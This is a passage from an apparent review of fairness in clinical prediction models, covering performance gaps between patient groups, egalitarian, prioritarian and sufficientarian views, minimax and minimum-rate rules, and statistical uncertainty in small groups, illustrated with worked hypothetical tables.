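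Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which performance gaps to expect between groups. In one simple case, risk factors such as blood pressure lead to the outcome in the same way in both groups, but one group has more of them. The best model is then calibrated within groups but has unequal error rates. In another case, a disease produces the same signs in both groups but is more common in one. A model that ignores group membership then has equal error rates, but the same score means a higher risk in the group with more disease. Good data therefore can't satisfy an auditor who demands equal sensitivity in the first case, or calibration within groups from that model in the second.

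They recommend comparing groups after adjusting for such differences. If group C's patients are reweighted to have group D's mix of risk scores, their sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, the same as group D's, so the mix explains the whole gap. If group D's patients with a score of 6% really had a risk of 9%, group D's sensitivity would be 43.5%, and the remaining gap of 6.5 points would be due to the model's error.

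The check can pass a model that assigns every patient in a group that group's base rate, as a calibration check can. It also relies on correctly recorded outcomes and on data that represent the patients the model will serve, so it would not have flagged the cost algorithm if the auditor had used cost as the outcome.

### From equal predictions to unequal care

A prediction helps only if the patient has a record for the model to score, a doctor acts on the result and the patient gets the treatment. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups will develop a disease, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% in both.

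| People who will develop the disease | Group J | Group K |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Have a record the model can score | 90 | 70 |
| Flagged (80% in both groups) | 72 | 56 |
| Doctor acts on the flag (90% and 80%) | 65 | 45 |
| Complete follow-up (90% and 75%) | 58 | 34 |

An audit of the model would find equal sensitivity because it would include only people with records. But 58 people in group J get treated, compared with 34 in group K. Improving the model can't close this gap, because only 42 people in group K would complete follow-up even if it flagged every case. If the 30 people without records enter the next dataset at all, they may be recorded as healthy, which would make group K's risk look lower than it is.

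Researchers have studied this part of the process far less than the models. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, published up to November 2022, of ways to reduce bias in clinical algorithms. Most reported success, but none had evaluated its method in a real clinical setting. Their results therefore concern predictions and don't show whether patients got better care.

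### Choosing the remedy

Petersen and colleagues caution that no method of diagnosing a performance gap is guaranteed to work. These checks are still a reasonable way to choose a remedy. The first check has to be done before the others because most of them rely on correct outcomes.

1. Compare patients from different groups who have the same score, using a measure of health that played no part in training, such as laboratory results. If one group is consistently sicker, change the target.
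2. Train the model with a quarter, a half and all of the worse-served group's data. If its error for that group is still falling, collect more. If the error has levelled off, more of the same data will probably be wasted.
3. If the error has levelled off but scores are still too high or too low for the group, try a more flexible model. If that fails, look for a faulty or missing measurement.
4. If the scores are right, compare the groups again after matching their mix of risks. A gap that disappears reflects the patients' circumstances, and retraining the model to remove it is likely to make someone's treatment worse. A better test may still help if the scores are too vague to guide treatment.
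5. Count how many people who need treatment get it, including those the model never scored. If the groups differ mainly in access, doctors' responses or follow-up, change the care.

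## Which clinical goods may be given up for equality?

Equality can mean at least four things for patients, and these meanings can conflict. For example, suppose that groups C and D from the section on treatment thresholds both have a threshold of 7.5%, and that statins prevent 27.5% of heart attacks.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks if nobody is treated | 100 | 70 |
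| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Heart attacks prevented | 22 | 10 |
| Heart attacks that still happen | 78 | 60 |

Treatment is equal because any two people with the same risk get the same decision, but performance is unequal because the model finds a larger share of the heart attacks in group C. Group C also gets more benefit. Treatment has narrowed the difference between the groups from 30 heart attacks to 18, but group C still has worse health. An auditor who wanted equal sensitivity would direct more care to group D, while a health minister who wanted equal health would direct it to group C.

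### What makes a gap unjust?

Hoche and colleagues do not call a performance gap between patient groups unfair if it comes from the illness, for instance because the outcome is harder to predict in some patients. They would still record it, so that doctors know when not to rely on the model. Their example, an alarm for circulatory failure in intensive care, may have a different kind of gap. The hospital's data did not record which patients had circulatory failure, so the developers defined it by low blood pressure and a blood test. Neurological patients often get drugs that keep their blood pressure high, so the definition suits them badly, a flaw that better design could fix.

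Hoche and colleagues then ask how large the gap is, how many patients it affects and how much harm it does. If a hospital sees very few patients from the worse-served group, they think correcting the model could do more harm than good overall, and suggest limiting its use instead. This is sensible for a single hospital, but a small minority is small in nearly every hospital, so if they all do this, patients in that minority may never get a model that works for them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much extra weight, if any, the worse-off should get, which philosophers have long debated.

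### The levelling-down objection

Some egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose some people see well and others are partly blind. If everyone went completely blind, the inequality would disappear, so on this view the world would be better in one way. Critics find that absurd, because nobody has gained anything. Parfit (1991) named this argument the levelling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?*, though Temkin points out in *Egalitarianism Defended* that opponents of equality had long used it.

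Arneson (2014) describes a closely related objection. If a software update would find more melanomas on light skin and make no difference on dark skin, anyone who values equality for its own sake has some reason to refuse it. Arneson thinks the increase in inequality would not justify the refusal to the patients who would lose out, but concedes that this judgment already assumes equality has no value in itself.

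Both objections rely on the premise, which philosophers call the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. Temkin rejects it because it would also rule out other values. Many people think it bad, for example, if a doctor who faked a drug trial enjoys a happy retirement, even if nobody is worse off for it. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the premise by arguing that freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue, unlike equality of outcome, can all be explained by their effects on people.

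Most egalitarians are pluralists, who treat equality as one value among several, so they can say that universal blindness would be better in one way but terrible overall. The objection is therefore decisive only against strict egalitarians, who value only equality. Few philosophers hold that view, but Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers adopt it by default when they judge fairness only by the size of the performance gap between groups.

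Other egalitarians reply that unequal standing is itself a harm. On this relational view, the point of equality is to let people live together as equals, without arrogance on one side and shame on the other. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) applies this view to tools that predict reoffending and argues that equal accuracy does not capture what matters about equality.

The relational view doesn't usually support levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. Black and White residents then had equal access to pools, but the closure showed that the city would rather have no pools than integrated ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast this with Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's ban on same-sex marriage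 was under challenge. Gay and lesbian residents understood that as support. A hospital could likewise withdraw a tool until its developer made it work for a neglected group, but patients whom the tool would have helped in the meantime would lose that benefit.

### Four views of one screening programme

Suppose a hospital can buy one of four versions of a lung cancer screening tool. Groups L and M each include 100 people with early lung cancer, and group L is poorer and less healthy. The versions cost the same and produce the same number of false alarms in each group. They differ only in how many cancers they find.

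| Version | Found in L | Found in M | Total | Gap | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 140 | 40 | Sum of benefits |
| 2 | 60 | 78 | 138 | 18 | Sufficiency, with a floor of 60 |
| 3 | 66 | 70 | 136 | 4 | Priority to the worse off |
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 110 | 0 | Strict equality |

Utilitarians want the largest sum of benefits, whoever receives them, so they choose version 1. They would also have to prefer a version that found only 41 cancers in group L and all 100 in group M, because it would find one more cancer in total, though many of them would be uncomfortable telling group L this.

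Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit (1997) discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent can do more good for one child but the other child is worse off. Nagel thinks helping the worse-off child is more urgent. In the screening example, version 3 is best if finding a cancer in group L counts for at least a third more than finding one in group M.

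The difficulty is deciding how much more a benefit to the worse-off group should count. The maximin principle is the extreme case because it considers only the worst-off group. Hoche and colleagues offer it to developers as one possible goal. Suppose group M had 10,000 cancers instead of 100. Maximin would then justify a change that raised sensitivity from 66% to 67% in group L and lowered it from 70% to 68% in group M, even though the change would find one more cancer in group L and miss 200 more in group M. A milder weight avoids this result, but the view doesn't specify what the weight should be.

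Temkin raises a different objection to prioritarianism in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. Many people would rather live in a society where some are at a level of 2,000 and others at 1,000 than in one where the levels are 20 and 10. They may still think the inequality is worse in the richer society. A prioritarian can explain why the richer society is better overall, but not why it is worse in this respect.

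Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough and don't mind gaps above that level. Part of the view's appeal comes from philosopher Roger Crisp's Beverly Hills case, in which someone can give fine wine to either the rich or the super-rich. Few people feel that the rich have the stronger claim. Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, bases priority for the worse off on compassion, which no longer applies once people have enough. Temkin replies that egalitarians have good reason to reject such intuitions.

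The hospital's choice of version depends on where it sets the floor. A floor of 50 leads to version 1 and a floor of 65 to version 3, while no version meets a floor of 70. With a floor of 60, a sufficientarian must also tell group L that finding the six additional cancers version 3 would detect in their group has no special priority.

Under strict equality, version 4 is the best choice, even though it misses 11 more cancers in group L and 15 more in group M than version 3 does. A tool that found no cancers would be just as good by that standard. A pluralist egalitarian can accept that version 4 is the most equal and still choose version 3, unless they value closing the gap between groups by one point more than finding 6.5 additional cancers.

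In this example, the group with lower sensitivity is also worse off in life. Fairness software often treats the two as equivalent, identifying the "disadvantaged" group from the model's performance alone. But in the example of groups C and D, sensitivity was lower in the healthier group, so a prioritarian concerned with health would favour the group the model already served better.

### Hedden's coins

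All four views judge a tool by its results. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) instead asks whether the prediction itself is fair, and argues that nearly all the statistical tests are the wrong way to find out. In Hedden's example, each person gets a coin at random, correctly labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. A predictor reports the chance on each label as that person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

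This doesn't seem unfair to anyone because of their room, since the predictor doesn't use the room and nobody could predict better. But suppose the first room has 12 people with coins labeled 75% and 8 with coins labeled 12.5%, the second has 10 with coins labeled 60% and 10 with coins labeled 40%, and the results match the labels exactly.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
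| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 31% | 48% |

The predictor satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten criteria that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require those ten, because a perfectly fair predictor can violate them.

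Hedden qualifies this argument. Unlike the rooms in his example, which don't affect how coins land, race affects people's health and has a history of oppression. A violated criterion may still be evidence that something is wrong. Calibration may also not be enough for fairness, and it can conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that each coin in one room had a 10% chance of heads and each coin in the other had a 30% chance. Only a predictor that used the room could be calibrated, and Hedden would be inclined to use it. This is close to the case in medicine for keeping race in an equation.

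Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example leaves out what makes medical prediction morally difficult. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but no patient can live through the same ten years a thousand times, so a patient's risk score comes from what happened to other people. They argue that this conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, and that a fair prediction may therefore have to meet further conditions, such as equal error rates. Their reply shows that the argument is incomplete, but it establishes only that equal error rates might be necessary.

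Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the usual case for calibration, which is that a score of 20% then means the same for everyone. Each patient belongs to many groups. Suppose 20% of the women with that score have a heart attack, and 20% of the men, so the score is calibrated by sex. Among the women, the rate could still be 30% for those with diabetes and 10% for those without. A diabetic woman who scores 20% therefore learns little from knowing that the score is right for women on average. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, so someone has to choose which groups count, on grounds other than calibration. Paulus and Kent similarly argue that a doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure but not her risk, which depends on whom the model treats as similar to her.

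Others doubt that calibration is required. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees no clear reason to treat algorithms differently. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets this condition, and unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

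These replies weaken the argument that calibration is the definition of fairness, but not the practical case for calibration. A woman deciding whether to take a statin needs the best available estimate of her risk, and Hu's argument is a reason to check calibration in more groups, including diabetic women.

### Hellman on unequal errors

Calibration helps a doctor decide what to believe, but fairness usually concerns what she does. Hellman (2020) builds on this distinction in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in her house. Her baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the doctor recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. The right decision depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, as well as on the probability of disease.

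Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A court that convicted White defendants only when their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants when their guilt was more likely than not, would be treating wrongful convictions as less serious for Black people. Unequal error ratios can be a sign of such a double standard.

As Hellman accepts, a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives doesn't prove that doctors weigh those errors differently for each group. The doctors here use the same threshold for everyone, but the ratios are 2.6 in group C and 0.57 in group D because the groups have different mixes of risk. The ratios alone might suggest that the doctors worry far more about needless treatment in group D.

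She still thinks that an unequal ratio creates obligations when the group has suffered discrimination. One is to spend more on checking the data, because the errors show how much depends on it. Another is to ask whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. Suppose people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison for that reason may predict accurately, but it harms them again because they were wronged before.

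In medicine, whether a risk score compounds an earlier injustice depends on what a high score leads to. If pollution has raised a man's risk of lung cancer, an accurate score gets him a scan, which partly makes up for the injustice. But if poor care has damaged his heart and a surgeon turns him down because his estimated risk of death is too high, the poor care harms him a second time. The surgeon may still be right to refuse, since an operation that is likely to kill him would not compensate him. The injustice then gives the hospital a reason to offer him something else, such as treatment to make him fit for surgery, not a reason to falsify the estimate.

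Hellman proposes two similar remedies. One, which she takes from the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, is to make errors less harmful. A higher false alarm rate matters less if a flag leads to a repeat blood test instead of a biopsy. The other is to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race. Hellman argues that American law probably forbids different thresholds for different races, but may allow the use of race in weighting other facts about a person. She also argues that benefits to other members of a group can't make up for unfairness to the people the tool scores. For example, a hospital could not excuse a tool that wrongly turned Black patients away by pointing out that other Black patients now had a shorter wait.

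Hedden and Hellman agree more than their titles and conclusions suggest. Both treat unequal error rates as possible evidence of unfairness, and both would often change something other than the score. Hedden compares the score to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. The best answer there may be to keep the charge and cut those drivers' taxes. If nobody will make that kind of offsetting change, he accepts that it may be right to alter or abandon a fair algorithm because of its effects. He and Hellman disagree mainly about how much an unequal error rate should worry a hospital before anyone has found the cause.

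### When treating one patient takes nothing from another

Finding a cancer in one patient doesn't normally prevent a doctor from finding one in another, so making the tool worse for group M does nothing for group L. Utilitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians reject this kind of levelling down, and so will pluralist egalitarians unless they give equality enormous weight. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow an exception when levelling down has indirect benefits, as in Benton County, but they doubt that developers collect the information needed to show such benefits.

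The harder cases are those in which one group gains a little and another loses more. The 2021 creatinine equation for kidney function is an example, if an estimate counts as acceptable when it is within 30% of measured GFR. In 1,000 people like those in the validation study, about 143 would be Black. Compared with the 2009 equation, the 2021 equation gives acceptable estimates to about three more Black patients and about 26 fewer other patients. A prioritarian could defend that only by counting one acceptable estimate for a Black patient as worth almost nine for other patients.

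That calculation leaves out much of what the task force cared about, including the objections to using race at all. It also leaves out a way to avoid the trade. Adding cystatin C gives more patients in both groups an acceptable estimate than the 2009 equation did, without using race. Where a laboratory can offer the test, the choice is between accuracy and money, so a hospital that forgoes the test to save money can't justify the lost accuracy on grounds of equality.

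### When someone must go without

Suppose one kidney suits four candidates. The first will die within months without it. The second is 25 and would gain the most years of life. The third has waited nine years. The fourth has waited eight, but would have waited ten if the old equation had not delayed his listing.

Giving the kidney to the first candidate respects need, but she may be too ill to gain much from it. Giving it to the second produces the most benefit, but a policy of always doing so would favour people who are young and otherwise healthy. Some candidates are in poor health because of earlier injustice, so the policy can compound injustice in the way Hellman describes. Allocating by waiting time requires no prediction and counts a year on dialysis the same for every patient, but it favours patients whose doctors referred them early.

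Redress favours the fourth candidate. It can correct waiting time rather than compete with it, as the credits that American transplant programmes gave Black candidates do. Someone who thinks race should never affect who gets a kidney could still support giving him back the two years he lost through an error. The third candidate did nothing wrong, and having to wait longer leaves her worse off. But she is ahead of him only because of the error, so her claim to keep her lead is weaker than if she had gained it fairly.

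This is also why taking from a better-off group is easier to justify when resources are scarce. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of American college sport, where prestigious men's programmes have long received much more money than women's. Colleges can't afford to fund every women's team at that level, so equality means spending less on some men's teams. The money taken from the men funds the women's teams, whereas missing a cancer in one patient group for the sake of parity does nothing for the other group.

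How far redress should go is more contentious. Paulus and Kent distinguish two aims in discrimination law: anticlassification, which is to stop decision-makers from treating individuals differently because of their group, and antisubordination, which is to end the lower status of whole groups. Restoring the waiting time a particular patient lost can serve both aims. Raising every Black candidate's priority until Black patients received a target share of kidneys would serve only the second, and would help some people the old equation never harmed. A transplant system cannot decide which aim to pursue by measuring a model's performance.

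People who agree about the past can still disagree about how to allocate scarce resources. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes research on a conflict between concentrating resources on those most likely to need them and making them available to everyone. In the earlier example of the clinic with 300 places, reserving more places for group D would prevent fewer heart attacks, so a prioritarian would support it only if group D were worse off than group C in some way that mattered more than heart disease.

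### Trust, stigma and respect

Net benefit does not count a patient's humiliation at learning that a formula adjusted her result for race, or a doctor's growing belief that Black bodies are different. Courts have sometimes recognized such harms. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a case about men denied a Social Security benefit available to women, the US Supreme Court counted the stigma of unequal treatment as an injury separate from the lost money.

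Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down, or achieving equality by making a model perform worse for some groups, can express unequal concern, create stigma and weaken solidarity between groups. They draw on legal cases and philosophy, not on measurements of how patients react. Patients might also lose trust in a hospital if they learned it had knowingly given them a less accurate result.

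Some of this can be tested. The example of groups E and F, in the section on race as an input, gives a rough threshold. Using race raised group E's net benefit from 17.8 to 22.2. The race-free tool would do group E more good if distrust of the tool that used race led more than a fifth of the patients who would otherwise have accepted its advice to refuse it. A trial could randomly assign clinics to one version or the other, tell patients how their clinic's version works, and record how many accept treatment and come back. It should also follow patients who refuse to answer questions about race, since they may be the ones who trust the clinic least.

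A trial of that kind would detect distrust only if it changed what patients did. A woman might take the tablets and still feel insulted, so researchers would have to ask her. They would also have to ask patients from each affected group how much accuracy they would give up to avoid the insult, using real figures for missed cancers or needless biopsies. They could also test whether doctors who use race-adjusted tools become more likely to believe in innate racial differences, and whether that affects how they treat other patients. If most patients in the group would accept the loss of accuracy, that would be a strong argument for a race-free tool in decisions that affect only themselves, but a weaker one for a transplant list, where the loss also affects other people.

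## How can a fairness trade-off be written into a predictive model?

Even after a hospital has asked its patients how much accuracy they would give up for a tool that performs more equally across groups, a developer has to turn their answer into a rule for choosing between models. Six kinds of rule are common, and they can select different models from the same data.

### Three models and six rules

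A hospital wants software that reads photographs of the retina and refers patients with diabetic eye disease to a specialist. Of its 10,000 patients with diabetes, 80% belong to group A and 20% to group B. In each group, one in ten patients has the disease, which makes 800 cases in A and 200 in B. The hospital can choose from three models that have the same false positive rate, so they differ only in how many cases they find.

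| | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Cases found in A | Cases found in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 70% | 720 | 140 | 860 |
| Model 2 | 72% | 72% | 576 | 144 | 720 |
| Model 3 | 84% | 75% | 672 | 150 | 822 |

Let a and b be the sensitivities in groups A and B. The average sensitivity over everyone with the disease is 0.8a + 0.2b, and the gap is the difference between a and b.

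| Rule | What the developer looks for | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best average | The largest 0.8a + 0.2b | Model 1 |
| Equality constraint | The best average with a gap of at most ε | Model 2 if ε is zero |
| Penalty on the gap | The largest average − λ × gap | Model 1, then 3, then 2 as λ grows |
| Worst-group rule | The largest value for the lower of a and b | Model 3 |
| Minimum rate | The best average with a and b both at least k | Model 1 if k is 70%, model 3 if k is 73% |
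| Welfare weights | The largest 0.8a + 0.2wb | Model 1 if w is below 4.8, model 3 if it is above |

### Averages, constraints and penalties

The best-average rule treats every missed case as equally bad, whoever the patient is. Its weakness is that a small group barely affects the average. If group B made up 2% of patients, a model could miss every case in that group and lose only two points of average sensitivity.

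An equality constraint treats any gap between groups as wrong in itself. If no gap is allowed, the hospital has to choose model 2, although model 3 would find 96 more cases in group A and six more in group B. Allowing some gap helps, but the result can depend heavily on the exact limit. With a limit of eight points, the hospital still has to choose model 2, but with a limit of nine it can choose model 3 and find 102 more cases.

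A penalty lowers a model's score according to the size of the gap between patient groups. Its weight, λ, is the number of points of average sensitivity the hospital would give up to narrow the gap by one point. Model 1 is best if λ is below 0.35, model 3 if it is between 0.35 and 1.13, and model 2 if it is above 1.13.

The arithmetic explains why a large penalty leads to levelling down. As long as group A is the better-served group:

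average − λ × gap = (0.8 − λ)a + (0.2 + λ)b

A small penalty therefore works like a welfare weight. At a λ of 0.35, a case in group B counts about 4.8 times as much as a case in group A. Once λ passes 0.8, the coefficient of a becomes negative, so finding another case in group A makes a model's result worse even if nothing changes for group B. A developer who sets λ by trial and error could pass that point without noticing.

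Constraints and penalties also depend on which gap the developer measures. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a net figure, so Elzayn and Goldin suggest that a regulator who cares about the largest gap, or about the sum of all gaps regardless of direction, should put that quantity directly into the formula.

### Protecting the worst-served group

The worst-group rule is also called minimax fairness, because it minimizes the maximum error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the model h that achieves:

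minimum over h of [ maximum over groups k of ε_k(h) ]

Here ε_k(h) is the model's error rate in group k. If the error rate is the share of cases missed, the three models' highest group error rates are 30%, 28% and 25%, so the hospital chooses model 3.

A minimax model, which makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, never does worse for any group than a model with equal error rates. Suppose a model has an error rate of 28% in every group. The minimax model's highest group error rate can't be above 28%, because the equal model reaches 28%, so no group's rate is above 28%.

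Diana and colleagues find the minimax model through a game between a "learner" and a "regulator". The learner first fits a model with each group weighted by its size. The regulator then increases the weight of the groups with the most errors, and the learner fits another model. After many rounds, the final predictor is a random choice among all the fitted models. The groups can overlap, so the method can protect women, older people, and older women, and the predictor doesn't need the patient's group as an input.

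This rule reflects a value judgment that only the worst-served group matters. A model with 76% sensitivity in both groups would rank above model 3, although it would find only two more cases in group B and 64 fewer in group A. Diana and colleagues note that if the rule counts only missed cases, flagging everyone is a perfect solution.

The worst-served group is also easy to misidentify. In the hospital records that Pfohl and colleagues used to compare worst-group methods, a group's average prediction error mostly followed how common the outcome was. About 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A rule that targets the group with the largest error may therefore focus on the group with the highest death rate, even if the model already predicts those deaths as well as possible. Pfohl and colleagues tried adjusting for this, but ordinary training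 was still hard to beat. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, notes a possible reason, which is that ordinary training sometimes finds the minimax solution anyway.

With more than two groups, several models can tie under the minimax rule. For example, two models might both have 75% sensitivity in the worst-served group, while in the next-worst group one has 78% and the other 88%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by choosing the model that performs better in the second-worst group.

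Diana and colleagues also offer a looser version, which caps every group's error rate and then minimizes the overall error. They note that raising the cap slightly can sometimes reduce the overall error a lot. In the eye clinic, a cap of 27% on missed cases is the same as a minimum sensitivity of 73%.

### A minimum rate for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose this kind of floor, which they call a minimum rate constraint, as their alternative to levelling down. It reflects the value judgment that care below a certain level is unacceptable for any group, and that above that level the total matters most. If the floor is 70%, all three models qualify and the hospital chooses model 1. If it is 73%, only model 3 qualifies. No model meets a floor of 80%, so the hospital would have to find a better model or do without one. With a floor, the developer has no reason to make the model worse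 for group A unless the change also improves results for group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues apply a floor by adjusting the decision threshold separately for each group after training. They try many combinations of thresholds and discard any that is both less accurate and less fair than another. They tested this on income data, in which an ordinary model gave positive predictions to far fewer women than men. When they enforced demographic parity, the rate of positive predictions for men fell as the gap closed. When they raised the minimum rate instead, the rate for women rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together.

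Reaching parity this way usually reduces accuracy more than levelling down does. But a model with a lower minimum rate gave women the same rate as the parity method, left men's predictions unchanged, and was more accurate. It left a gap between women's and men's rates, which Mittelstadt and colleagues are willing to accept. They also want hospitals to pay for the extra follow-up that more false positives would require.

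Separate thresholds require knowing the patient's group at the time of the decision, and an image may not come with that information. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, avoid this by training the model to infer the group from the image. They train 21 small models on different parts of the data, require each to meet the sensitivity floor on patients it was not trained on, and combine their predictions by vote. On one set of skin images, the best accuracy available at each floor between 50% and 100% averaged 67.7%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary training. They say the people who deploy a model have to set the floor case by case.

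A floor on sensitivity can still harm the group it is meant to protect. In the earlier statin example, a floor of 80% would have the same effect as lowering group D's threshold to 5%, which reduced the group's net benefit by 42%. The eye clinic avoids this problem only because its three models have the same false positive rate. When those rates differ, a developer should combine the floor with a limit on false positives, or set the floor on net benefit instead.

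### Weights and the consequences of decisions

A welfare weight is how much more a benefit to one group counts than the same benefit to another. Switching from model 1 to model 3 loses 48 cases in group A and gains 10 in group B, so the switch is worthwhile only if a case in B counts more than 4.8 times as much as a case in A. Model 2 is not the best choice at any positive weight, because model 3 is better for both groups.

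Fallah and colleagues discuss the common approach of weighting each group equally instead of each person. In the eye clinic, this makes a patient in group B count four times as much as a patient in group A, which is not quite enough to shift the choice away from model 1.

A weight doesn't guarantee anyone a decent level of care. With a weight of 5, the hospital would rank model 3 above model 1, but it would also rank a model with 100% sensitivity in group A and 63% in group B above model 3. A hospital that finds this unacceptable also needs to set a minimum sensitivity for each group.

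The weights so far have applied to cases found, but finding a case is useful only if treatment helps. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) start from the consequences of decisions and allow error rates to differ. Their example is a public defender's office in California that could offer clients free rides to court. They simulated a policy of giving rides to the clients for whom each dollar would prevent the most missed appearances. With a budget of $80,000, the policy would spend an average of $7.40 on each White client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tended to live farther from the courthouse.

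A policymaker may want both high attendance and similar spending across groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues write this as:

utility = average value of the outcomes − sum over groups of λ_g × (difference between spending per person in group g and overall)

Applying this formula to a simulated population identified the policy that a hypothetical policymaker would like best. Equal spending sacrificed too many court appearances, and maximizing appearances left too large a difference in spending. Requiring equal false negative rates also failed to produce that policy.

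The eye clinic could likewise count people whose sight it saves. Suppose the disease progresses faster in group B, so that early treatment saves the sight of one in two patients found there, but only one in ten in group A. Model 1 would then save the sight of 142.0 people on average, and model 3 would save the sight of 142.2. Model 3 is slightly better even without extra moral weight on group B, because the benefit per case is five times as large in that group. If the benefit were only twice as large, model 3 would be better only if the moral weight exceeded 2.4. The developer should keep the relative benefit and the moral weight separate, because doctors can correct the relative benefit with evidence, whereas the moral weight is a value judgment.

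In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied fairness rules based on equality, priority for the disadvantaged, the worst-off group and minimum levels. They proved that the best possible trade-offs always come from applying thresholds to each person's risk, usually different ones for each group. A developer who writes a fairness rule may therefore be choosing different thresholds for different groups without saying so. In one of their examples, a model learned to apply different thresholds even though it had no access to group membership.

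Under some fairness rules, such as one requiring equal positive predictive values, the best policy can have an upper risk threshold, so that doctors treat patients at moderate risk but not those at the highest risk. Few hospitals would knowingly accept this, so a developer should check which patients would receive treatment under a rule before adopting it.

### Drawing the trade-off curve

A hospital needs to know what is achievable before it chooses a floor or a weight. A trade-off curve, or fairness-accuracy frontier, shows the models that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another. To estimate it, a developer trains many models with different weights, penalties or thresholds, tests each on new patients, and discards every model that another one beats on all the measures.

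Which models are on the trade-off curve depends on the measures plotted. If the curve plots sensitivity in group A against sensitivity in group B, models 1 and 3 are on it but model 2 is not. If it plots the average against the gap, model 2 is on it too, since no other model has a gap of zero. Fallah and colleagues count a model as beaten only if another is at least as good for both groups and has a gap no larger, so model 2 would also be unbeaten by their definition. A hospital that sees only the second curve may mistake levelling down for a reasonable compromise, so each point on that curve should come with the results for both groups.

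Wilms and Heitz show that a developer can also calculate the outer limit of the curve from the spread of true risks in each group, without building the models. If the hospital's current model falls well inside that limit, using the same information better could help both groups.

### Why small groups make the curve uncertain

The eye clinic has only estimates of the sensitivities. Suppose it tested the models on 500 people with the disease, 400 from group A and 100 from group B. These are the approximate 95% confidence intervals.

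| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 87% to 93% | 61% to 79% |
| Model 3 | 80% to 88% | 67% to 83% |

The hospital can be fairly sure that group A would lose from a switch to model 3, but not that group B would gain. Testing both models on the same patients helps, but not enough to establish a gain. Even if model 3 found every patient in group B that model 1 found, plus five more, a result that one-sided would occur about 6% of the time between equally good models. The weight needed to justify the switch is just as uncertain. It would be 2.4 if the true gain in group B were 10 points instead of five, and 9.6 if the gain were 2.5 points.

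*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that outside vendors control, includes a real example in which one group in the test data had 42 people. The original model detected 12 of the group's 18 positive cases, a sensitivity of 67% (95% interval, 44% to 88%). A fairness method raised sensitivity to 72% by detecting one more case, but false alarms among the other 24 people rose from three to ten.

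Even the intervals can mislead when a group is very small. Developers often calculate them with the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the test patients and measures how much the result varies. If a group has five sick patients and the model found all of them, sensitivity is 100% in every new sample, so the interval shows no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the method is unreliable in extremely small samples and uses Bayesian modelling instead.

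A developer who wants to be confident of meeting a floor has to aim above it. Rystrøm and colleagues calculate the sensitivity a model should reach on the data used to tune it:

target = k + z × √[k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n)]

Here k is the floor, m and n are the numbers of the group's sick patients in the tuning data and the later test data, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With a floor of 73% and 100 sick patients in each dataset, the target is 83%. With 1,000 in each, it is 76%. A developer can usually reach a higher target by flagging more people, so a smaller group may end up with more false alarms because it is small.

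Limited data can also change the trade-off. In simulations by Fallah and colleagues, a planner who put nearly all the weight on one group got a model that in effect weighted the groups more evenly than she had intended. The weighted total can look almost right even when one group has gained and the other has lost, because the gain and the loss partly cancel.

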